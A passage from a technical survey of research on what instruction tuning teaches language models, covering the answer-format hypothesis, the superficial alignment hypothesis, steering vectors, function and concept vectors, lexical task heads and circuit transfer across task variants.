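Kung and Peng supplied the best-known early evidence for this view by altering the training prompts of a T5 model with 770 million parameters. In one experiment, they reduced the Super-NaturalInstructions definition of each classification task to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. Models trained and tested this way scored almost the same as models with full definitions, whether they had 10 training items per task or 800. In another, they kept the definition but gave a worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, this also made almost no difference. At 200 items, models trained with correct examples scored slightly higher.

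So a model can gain from tuning without learning to use definitions. It may still have learned something about the tasks, because each control left another source of information in place. The prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct examples, and those with a wrong example still had the full definition. The model trained on correct answers throughout, and neither control paired instructions with the wrong tasks, as training with permuted instructions would.

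A further test shows that the tuned models did infer tasks from examples. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, every version of the model scored lower, including the one fine-tuned on wrong examples. Most of the tasks with large drops were analogies, where the example shows which relation to apply. Fine-tuning on wrong examples would not have taught that version to rely on them, so it had probably learned to do so in pretraining.

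They repeated the experiment on definitions with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. All prompts included one example.

| Model | Definition | Classification, exact match | Free text, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | Full | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA, tuned on the collection | Full | 59.2 | 48.8 |
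| LLaMA, tuned on the collection | Stripped | 56.6 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Full | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Stripped | 41.7 | 34.8 |

When the task definition was removed, Alpaca's score on free-text tasks fell by almost ten points, three times as much as the tuned LLaMA's. Training on varied instructions may make a model depend more on their content. But the comparison is confounded, because the tuned LLaMA had been trained on prompts without the definition and Alpaca had not.

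### A model learns the form of the answer first

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, measured how quickly a model fine-tuned on one task starts using that task's answer format on others. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on a single inference dataset where every answer is "True" or "False". During training, they tested it on quiz questions from TriviaQA, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of the quiz questions. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate from English to German.

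They then separated format from content by shuffling the labels in the training data. The shuffled data kept the template, the sentences and the two permitted words, but the label no longer had anything to do with the sentences. For the same batch of inputs, they compared the gradient $g$ from the real data, which is the direction in which training pushes the weights, with the gradient $g_{\text{format}}$ from the shuffled data:

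$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{format}} \rVert}$$

At the start of training, the cosine was close to 1, so nearly everything the model was learning could also be learned from data with meaningless labels. After 400 steps, the cosine had fallen to about 0.2.

Here format learning made the model worse at other tasks, so Wang and colleagues split the training into two stages. They first froze the model and trained only a *soft prompt*, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. They expected the soft prompt to absorb the format. They then froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. For tasks in another format, they removed the soft prompt.

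The resulting models kept much more of their ability on other tasks, and improved on some. Training on true-or-false inference made mT5 better at summarising, and training on English-to-French translation helped with other language pairs. The answer format of inference is useless for a summary, so something else must have carried over, but it need not have been a task representation. Wang and colleagues suggest that inference training taught the model to stick to its source text, a general habit that is consistent with the format hypothesis. In one of their examples, the untuned model's summary of a report on the Italian Grand Prix named the British one, and the tuned model's summary named the right race. They also can't guarantee that the soft prompt absorbed only format.

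In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and a series of OLMo-1B pretraining checkpoints on single tasks, then tested them with three kinds of prompt: the template used in training, a readable instruction, and the bare input and output. All test prompts included four examples. Llama did about equally well with the training template and the instruction, and worst with bare inputs. The performance of early OLMo checkpoints depended heavily on whether the test used the training template, but later checkpoints did as well with an instruction. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning teaches the model how to format its response, while the ability to follow instructions grows with pretraining.

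They also found that models tuned on classification did 61.4% worse than their base models on tasks that require writing, averaged over the checkpoints. For models tuned on writing tasks, classification scores changed by an average of 0.3%. This small change is only limited evidence that tuning on writing does no harm, because the base models were already guessing at classification and their scores had little room to fall.

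Some of Sun and Dredze's results are hard to explain with the format hypothesis. Fine-tuning helped most on datasets where the base model had shown no ability even with four examples. For classification, they scored the model by which permitted label it gave the highest probability, so a badly formed answer couldn't lower the score. Knowing the permitted answers also doesn't explain well why tuning OLMo on one inference dataset raised its scores on others, or why tuning it on one paraphrase dataset lowered its scores on others.

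### Instruction following without instructions

If instruction tuning mostly teaches what an answer looks like, a model should be able to learn it from answers alone. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, using 1,030 pairs of instructions and answers. They replaced every instruction with an empty string and trained the model only on the answers, keeping the markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid I)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given its instruction $I$. Their training raises $p(y \mid \text{empty})$ instead, so the loss contains nothing about how instructions relate to answers.

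They also trained models on one narrow kind of data at a time, such as poems written to a title. They then gave each model a broad set of requests, and another language model compared its replies with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
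| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Hewitt and colleagues estimated that a little under 10% of the answers began by restating the question, which could have exposed the model to the instructions. When they removed most of these restatements, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost unchanged. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones did not change their conclusions either.

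They then wrote three rules by hand and used them to scale the base model's probability for each possible next word. One rule gradually raised the probability that the text would end, another penalised repetition, and the last changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, but Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with them, about as many as after training on maths or poems. This result is the most direct support for the format hypothesis in the early work, because the experimenters knew exactly what they had added.

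To explain these results, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a base model already prefers the right answer to other answers, but gives a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer at all. They tested this by checking how often

$$p(y \mid I) > p(y' \mid I)$$

where $y$ is the answer to instruction $I$ and $y'$ is the answer to a random other instruction. It held 80.4% of the time in the base version of Llama-2-7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning. In OLMo the two figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

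However, the test is easy to pass. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a model can rank an answer about tiramisu above one about tax law by using the topic alone. Ranking a tiramisu recipe above a history of tiramisu would be harder. Broad requests like those used for the win rates have the same weakness, because their wording usually makes clear what sort of text should follow.

The models trained on narrow data also didn't simply copy the form of that data. A model tuned on poems wrote recipes and biographies when asked for them, and used the style of its training data only for requests that resembled that data. In contrast, mT5 answered "True" to quiz questions. The range of answers in the training data may explain the difference. Two words can answer every item in an inference dataset, so a model can fit that data while producing nothing else, but a model that writes poems has to keep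 most of its command of language. Sun and Dredze's contrast between classification and writing is consistent with this explanation. The model learned something more general than a format from the poems, perhaps the habit of responding to the user's text rather than continuing it as a base model would. Training on the chess games, which contain no ordinary prose, didn't produce this habit.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

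Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after finding that about 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches format. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Others showed that retraining only the last layer, which turns hidden states into words, is not enough for reasoning tasks. The two sides had no shared measure of "superficial".

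Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a level of performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

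The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

No method can compute the shortest program, so they search for short ones. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on the complexity. Each program is a Python script that loads the model and adapts it, and its length includes any data in the script but not standard software libraries. The script can contain a prompt, a small set of training examples for fine-tuning the model, or the weights of a small adapter. They compress text with the model itself, so a text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, and a highly probable prompt takes up very few.

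The base version of OLMo 3 32B solved 72.2% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K collection when adapted with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without adaptation, the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised OLMo 3 7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The last few points required far larger programs. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at maths until its programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

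After post-training, however, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached with SmolLM3 also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. But the models' post-training data included training examples for the maths problems, so these results partly reflect direct practice.

The short programs show that a base model needs little information to do these tasks well, but not that the information concerns format. Picking one task out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so 4,358 bits are more than enough to specify both the task and the form of the answer. The shortest programs were mostly prompts with examples, which convey both. The restated hypothesis therefore fits the read-out hypothesis as well as the format hypothesis. It is harder to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning has to build task representations from nothing, at least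 for the first large gains. What a model learns from the later megabytes is harder to describe as format, although shorter programs may exist that nobody has found.

### Forgetting that follows the format

More recently, in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 50,000 worked maths solutions with boxed final answers. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and told them to return only a letter. Qwen3-4B failed to follow this instruction on 11.4% of questions before the maths training and 63.7% afterwards, when over half of its replies contained a boxed answer. A grader that accepted only a bare letter would have recorded a large fall in accuracy, but when Ren and colleagues extracted the chosen option from each reply, accuracy had fallen only from 69.4% to 68.1%. Fine-tuning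 had changed the form of the answers on a task outside the training data and left the ability to do it almost intact.

Their explanation starts from the effect of one training step on an unrelated prediction. Part of this effect is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \, (g_o^\top g_u)(\mathbf{h}_o^\top \mathbf{h}_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $u$ is the token in the training text and $o$ the token in the other prediction. Each $g$ records how the model's word probabilities would have to change to favour that token, and each $\mathbf{h}$ is a final hidden state. Maths solutions repeatedly make openings such as "To solve this" more probable. Each step takes only a little probability from the letters A to D on an exam question, but thousands of steps push the same way. The more alike the hidden states for the two prompts are, the more of the push carries over. The same arithmetic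 can produce gains, since training one task to answer with a letter will help another that needs a letter, without any representation of either task.

If this is right, changing the labels in the prompt should change where the damage occurs. Ren and colleagues first trained base models to answer MMLU questions in a layout with the labels "Question" and "Answer". They then trained the models on maths, using either the same labels or "Problem" and "Result". The table shows the share of MMLU questions, asked in the original layout, that the models answered in the required form.

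| Base model | Before maths training | After, same labels | After, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 44.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 68.6% | 100.0% |

Whether Llama kept the habit it had learned depended on two words in the layout. With the labels from the maths training, it answered in the required form on only 46.5% of exam questions. Answer habits can evidently attach to very shallow features of a prompt, as one would expect from the format hypothesis.

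The maths scores from this experiment support the other side. Llama's maths training used only the labels "Problem" and "Result", and its accuracy with them rose from 5.5% to 35.8%. With "Question" and "Answer", it rose almost as much, from 5.7% to 33.4%. Qwen3-4B's final scores in the two layouts were within a point of each other. The improvement in maths therefore depended far less on the labels than the answer habit did. However, swapping two labels is a small change of format, and maths was a trained task here, so these scores are not direct evidence about held-out tasks.

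### Working habits

Learning an answer format can't explain gains on jobs that take dozens of steps and have no fixed answer, but learning general habits might. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the Surge AI model that improved at software engineering after training on other professional work. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which requires fixing problems in real code, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

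In 731 pairs of attempts at the same coding tasks, the tuned model issued about as many commands to look things up as the base model, but less of what it read was repeated material (14.3% against 22.5%). Its changes added 112 lines of code on average, compared with 416 for the base model. It also ran formal tests more often and was more likely to keep editing after a test had passed.

Ritchie and colleagues also compared individual attempts. They used another model to trace where each failure began, and people checked its reports. In one coding task, the base model moved some functions and confirmed that the new versions loaded, but left other code calling the old ones. The tuned model searched for those calls and fixed them. The base model made a similar mistake in an office task on a library catalogue. It worked from a partial extract of 44 books without checking whether it was complete,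 while the tuned model first compared two views of the file. Ritchie and colleagues group such differences under four habits: setting the right immediate goal, keeping track of the situation, keeping the overall requirements in mind, and verifying the result.

These habits plausibly produced the gain, but the study doesn't establish that they did. The close comparisons cover only tasks that the base model failed and the tuned model passed, including 77 in SWE-Bench Pro. The net gain on that benchmark was 5.8 points across 731 tasks, or about 42 tasks, so the tuned model must have failed about 35 that the base model had solved. The study didn't include a version of the model trained on the habits alone. The habits may have come from the first stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that training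 made the model more reliable at applying what it had learned in pretraining, which could also fit the read-out hypothesis.

### One direction for every input

If fine-tuning makes the same change whatever the task, that change should be visible inside the model. Two studies from 2025 found something like this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines models that draw conclusions their fine-tuning data only implied. The researchers had tuned the models with LoRA, whose added weights can in principle alter each hidden state differently. They recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity was close to 1 or −1, which means the adapter was adding or subtracting roughly the same direction, even in the unrelated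 passage.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), researchers used RL to improve models' mathematics, training only fixed vectors added to the hidden states. In nearly all combinations of model and dataset, this gave similar gains to training all the weights, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. The researchers interpret this as evidence that training amplifies features the model already has. This interpretation depends on their stated assumption that a fixed vector can't create new features.

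How much could a fixed vector do for a model that has to choose between tasks? Suppose the query is "hot", and the instruction asks for either the antonym or the French word. Let $\mathbf{u}_a$ be the vector with which the model scores the word $a$. Leaving aside the rescaling before the last step, the lead of "cold" over "chaud" in the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ is

$$G(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{cold}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{chaud}}) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

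To answer correctly, the model must score "cold" above "chaud" under the antonym instruction and below it under the French instruction, so the lead of "cold" over "chaud" must be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Adding a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the final state changes both leads by the same amount, $(\mathbf{u}_{\text{cold}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{chaud}}) \cdot \mathbf{v}$. If the leads are 3 and 1, the model outputs "cold" both times, and a shift of −2 corrects the French answer without changing the antonym answer. If the leads are 1 and 3, no single shift can make the first positive and the second negative. A fixed vector at the end of the network can therefore correct a general bias towards English, but only if the base model already gives "cold" a larger lead under the antonym instruction than under the French one. A vector added at an earlier layer can do more,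 because later layers may respond to it differently for different tasks.

### Choosing between tasks with the same format

The main objection to the format hypothesis is that some tasks share both inputs and answer type, such as the comparatives and antonyms that *Patches of Nonlinearity* pairs on the same adjectives. The format, a single adjective, doesn't determine whether the answer for "hot" should be "hotter" or "cold". If fine-tuning makes a model give the right one more often, the gain can't come from format.

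Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that base models often make this choice correctly already. OLMo-2's base model did well on simple tasks from written instructions, so fine-tuning can explain little of that success. The objection therefore applies only when the base model chooses wrongly on a test that doesn't penalise the form of its answer. Sanh and colleagues' tests come close to this condition, because they considered only the valid options and T0 still beat its untuned counterpart. Learning which labels are permitted can't explain T0's advantage, though learning not to favour one label regardless of the question might explain part of it.

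The objection is weaker against general habits. In a long job, a model that has learned to reread the request before finishing may switch to the right task after starting the wrong one. Its choice of task may then improve without any clearer internal state for the right task. A one-word answer leaves no room for this habit, so short tasks with matched inputs and answers are a fairer test.

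## Whether a task has one representation across prompt formats

A prompt can call for the opposite of "hot" through an instruction, a list of examples, a question in French or a multiple-choice quiz. If a model represents the antonym task in much the same way across these formats, training that makes the representation clearer in one format should help in the others. But if the model has a separate representation for each format, strengthening the one for open questions may not improve its answers to the multiple-choice quiz.

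The answer also affects how to interpret tests in unfamiliar formats. Losing most of the gain on a held-out task in such a test would normally favour the format hypothesis over the other two. But if task codes are specific to a format, the strengthening hypothesis predicts the same loss. So does the read-out hypothesis, if later layers that have learned to act on one code don't respond to another.

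### Function vectors in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for seven tasks, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple: fruit"), causes and effects ("rain: wet"), translation, past tenses and plurals. They put each task in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of task and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.

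Every prompt taught the task through examples. In multiple choice, each example gave a word, such as "spherical", four options, such as "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy", and the letter of the right one. Opiełka and colleagues used Todd and colleagues' patching procedure to find the heads that matter, but averaged each head's effect over all the formats. They then summed the outputs of the top few heads for each prompt.

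The resulting vectors grouped by format rather than by task. The vector for antonyms in an open question and the one for antonyms in multiple choice had a cosine similarity close to 0. Vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90.

The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the word it chose, so answering with a letter instead of a word doesn't explain the split. Using different heads in each format doesn't fully explain it either. In the larger Llama model, three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, but their outputs for the same task were nearly orthogonal between open questions and multiple choice. Within multiple choice, the outputs of these heads did group by task.

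### Heads chosen for invariance

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs stay the same across formats. They scored each head with representational similarity analysis, which measured how well the similarities between the head's outputs matched a pattern in which two prompts count as alike if they share a task and different if they don't. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a *concept vector*.

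These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different ones. The top 20 heads in each ranking had one in common in Llama 8B, none in Llama 70B, four in Qwen 7B and one in Qwen 72B. The overlap in Qwen 7B is still larger than chance would give. The model has 784 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about half a head on average, and two random sets of 100 would share about 13. The top 100 heads in each ranking shared 39.

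Concept vectors grouped mainly by task, but partly because the heads were chosen for that property. A better test is whether the vectors have the same effect on the model regardless of the format they came from. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts, with three examples of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation. When the query "salty" followed three antonym pairs and two translations, Llama 70B normally gave the start of the French word for "salty" a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

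| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded the task as well as the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly encoded that an answer starts with a bracket. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts made French words more likely almost as much as those from French prompts did, so both may partly encode a general signal for a foreign language.

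Over all the tasks, concept vectors from another format more often kept a positive effect, and the model's predictions depended less on where the vector came from. The vectors' effect could also adapt to the language of the prompt. When the ambiguous prompt was in Spanish, concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym.

But concept vectors steered the model more weakly than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had very little effect on prompts without examples. Patching did not identify the concept heads as important either. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a function vector can start a task on its own, while a concept vector can only amplify one that the prompt already contains. They leave open whether the concept heads detect the task and pass it to the function-vector heads, or form a backup that normally has little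 effect.

The strengthening hypothesis requires a state that is both stable across prompt formats and able to change behaviour. In these models, the heads that best met one condition mostly did not meet the other.

### Low similarity and a shared component

Opiełka and colleagues take the near-zero similarity between formats as a sign that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no shared antonym code that a linear method could find. This conclusion is too strong. Suppose that the vector for task $t$ in format $f$ is the sum of two parts,

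$$\mathbf{v}_{t,f} = \mathbf{c}_t + \mathbf{s}_f$$

where $\mathbf{c}_t$ is the same in every format and $\mathbf{s}_f$ is the same for every task. Let all the parts be at right angles to each other, with a length of 1 for the task parts and 3 for the format parts. Then

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_{t,f}, \mathbf{v}_{t',f}) = \frac{9}{10}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{v}_{t,f}, \mathbf{v}_{t,f'}) = \frac{1}{10}$$

In an invented example with numbers similar to the measured ones, two different tasks in the same format have a similarity of 0.9, while one task in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even though its vectors in both formats contain exactly the same task component. Subtracting the average vector for each format before comparing tasks would show whether the actual vectors contain such a component.

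Some evidence suggests that formats can shift vectors in this way. The concept vectors in *From Stories to Features* (2026) each separate a concept from its opposite and, unlike those of Opiełka and colleagues, do not represent tasks. Changing the prompt format moved them only slightly, with average similarities of 0.90 to 0.98 between formats. Across 1,036 pairs of concepts, most of the movement was along a few shared directions.

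Opiełka and colleagues also report a patching experiment that suggests the formats share a component. They took an attention head's average output on prompts in one format and inserted it into an uninformative prompt in another. The table gives the largest average rise in the probability of the right answer from patching any single head of Llama 70B.

| Output taken from | Put into | Rise in probability |
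|---|---|---|
| Open, French | Open, English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | Open, English | 0.23 |
| Open, English | Open, French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open, French | 0.12 |
| Open, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

An attention head's output from multiple-choice prompts helped the model answer open questions, despite the low similarity between the two formats. Its output from open questions had very little effect on multiple-choice answers. This could mean that the multiple-choice format needs its own representation of the task, but choosing a letter also requires the model to compare the options, which a single head may have little control over.

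This result does not contradict the "salty" example. In that example, the researchers multiplied the summed vector by 10 before adding it, which amplified any format component along with the task. In the patching experiment, they replaced the output of one head, so the rest of the model could still set the format.

Evidence from wordings also shows that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a vector will transfer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tests a vector from each of eight wordings of a task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", on the other seven. For the tasks with the best results, accuracy in the base version of Llama fell by less than ten percentage points when the wording changed. In both versions of Gemma, the vectors for plurals were at least 99% accurate on new wordings. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between the vectors from two wordings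 explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred.

However, all the wordings named the task. A prompt such as "antonym(hot) =" already specifies the task, so the vector may have added little more than a signal to answer immediately in one word. The wordings were also all open-ended questions, so the study can't show whether a vector still works when the format changes to multiple choice.

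### Heads whose output names the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, presented at ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing between formats. They wanted to explain why the same model can do a task with one prompt and fail with another. On antonyms, for example, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

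They used 17 simple tasks and 13 models, and compared written instructions in several wordings with lists of examples. For prompts that the model answered correctly, they took each head's output at the last token and converted it directly into words, as Todd and colleagues had done with function vectors. A head passed on a prompt if at least one of its top ten words described the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. Heads that passed on at least 10% of prompts in one style counted as *lexical task heads* for that style.

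One head in layer 16 produced "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list that paired countries with their capitals. When the task was to name a product's maker, the same head produced "companies". On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

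Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heads' outputs have the same effect whichever prompt style they come from. They averaged the outputs over many prompts for a task so that the average would not favour one answer. They then multiplied the averages by various constants and inserted them into prompts containing only a query, such as "Japan:". This restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not work.

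The words that define a lexical task head often describe the kind of answer as well as the task. A head that produces "cities" or "French" may encode only that the answer should be a city or a French word. That would greatly narrow the possible answers without specifying the relation, much like the heads Yang, Cho and Inoue found that point towards the permitted labels. The currency control can't rule this out, because it calls for a different kind of answer. Antonyms and synonyms would make a better pair, since both tasks can take the same input word and call for another word as the answer.

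The selection rule is also lenient, because one suitable word among ten, on one prompt in ten, is enough to select a head. Yang and colleagues had three other language models write new lists of task words, and these lists selected comparable heads. This makes it less likely that the choice of words determined the result, but it doesn't address the low threshold.

### Failures from weak activation

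Instructions and examples may lead to the same task signal, but Yang and colleagues propose that some prompts fail because that signal is too weak. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. Adding examples to a prompt also increased both. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the size of their outputs rose with accuracy.

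They tested what caused the failures by replacing the outputs of the lexical task heads on failed prompts with averages from successful prompts. Scaling up these averages corrected some failures. It also made more of the *retrieval heads*, whose outputs decode to an answer such as "Tokyo", produce the right answer. This suggests that the lexical task heads signal the task and the retrieval heads then find the matching fact. But these corrections don't show that weak activation of the lexical task heads caused the original failures, because a strong enough push towards a task might correct an answer that was wrong for another reason.

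In other cases, the prompt activated a competing task. After the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of the maker, Dodge. The second example fits both naming a product's maker and naming its country, and the heads for the country task became more active. In a similar test with lists of numbers, the model picked the even number 94% of the time when the examples made that rule clear, but never when the examples also fitted the rule "pick the first number". Yang and colleagues count this as failure, though picking the first number is a reasonable reading of the examples.

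Weak activation gives the strengthening hypothesis a plausible mechanism. If a model fails on some prompts because it barely activates the heads for a task, fine-tuning could make it activate them more strongly, which would help with both instructions and examples. This would work only if those heads carry enough of the task to change the answer, and how much they carry varied greatly between tasks in the patching experiments.

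### Why the two findings can both hold

The two studies selected heads in different ways, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether tasks have a common representation. Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads with the largest effect on the answer (function-vector heads), while Yang and colleagues selected heads whose outputs resemble a description of the task (lexical heads). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical heads for the 17 tasks mostly differed from the top 20 function-vector heads.

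The way heads are selected can change how many are shared, even when comparing the same formats. Davidson and colleagues also compared instructions with examples, but they ranked heads by their effect and found only 4 to 7 shared heads among the top 20 for each format. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, most heads were shared. A model can therefore use common heads to represent a task in both formats while other heads with larger effects differ.

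The studies also varied different aspects of format. Yang and colleagues' prompts were all open questions with short answers. A few of the instructions listed the permitted answers, such as four musical instruments, but the model still had to write one out. Opiełka and colleagues changed the language and introduced multiple choice with lettered options, which requires the model to do more than recall a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that vectors often still work when the wording changes. Together, the results suggest that changing the wording matters least and switching between open questions and multiple choice matters most, but no one has compared all these changes with a single method.

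Even when prompt formats share many heads, those heads may produce different outputs in each format. Three heads mattered in all of Opiełka and colleagues' formats, but their outputs in two of the formats were nearly orthogonal. Yang and colleagues' patching results are therefore more important than the 73% figure, because they show that the heads' outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects.

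Lexical task heads may have more in common with concept heads, since both are defined by information that stays recognisable when the prompt changes. Neither study tested whether they are the same heads, and their effects differ. The lexical heads could induce a task in a prompt containing only a query, while the concept vectors did almost nothing without examples.

### Circuits for variants of one task

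A task representation is only one part of how a model produces an answer. Two other studies from 2026 compare whole circuits, including the connections between their parts.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. They used GPT-2 Small and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 32 variants kept the relation between input and output but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For instance, a sentence might be active or passive, or involve two or three people.

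To test a circuit $C$, they disabled everything outside it and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A circuit score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored clearly below the circuit found on the second variant.

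| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In fewer than a third of the pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. Some failures were large. In Qwen, for example, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. In most pairs, though, one circuit worked on both variants. That circuit may contain the other variant's mechanism, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

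A single circuit that works on two tasks can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama using a mixture of addition and object-finding prompts. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on object-finding, while the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on object-finding. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the object-finding circuit. A circuit that works on both open questions and multiple choice could likewise be a combination of two, so its success would not show that the formats share a mechanism.

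Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason for caution in the other direction. They studied one simple task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains a random sequence of words such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C" again, and the model has to produce "D". They varied how common the words were in the training text and repeated each circuit search three times with new data, which gave 75 circuits.

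Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, the overlap between circuits for different frequencies was only 0.37, by the measure that Pandere and colleagues used for heads, but repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave hardly more overlap, at 0.39. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Connections found for only one group also helped almost as much on the others. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used separate parts of the network, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

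Different connections are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues' main evidence is stronger because they tested whether each circuit works on the other variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. But even if only one circuit fails this test, the two may still share a mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, not to a separate mechanism.

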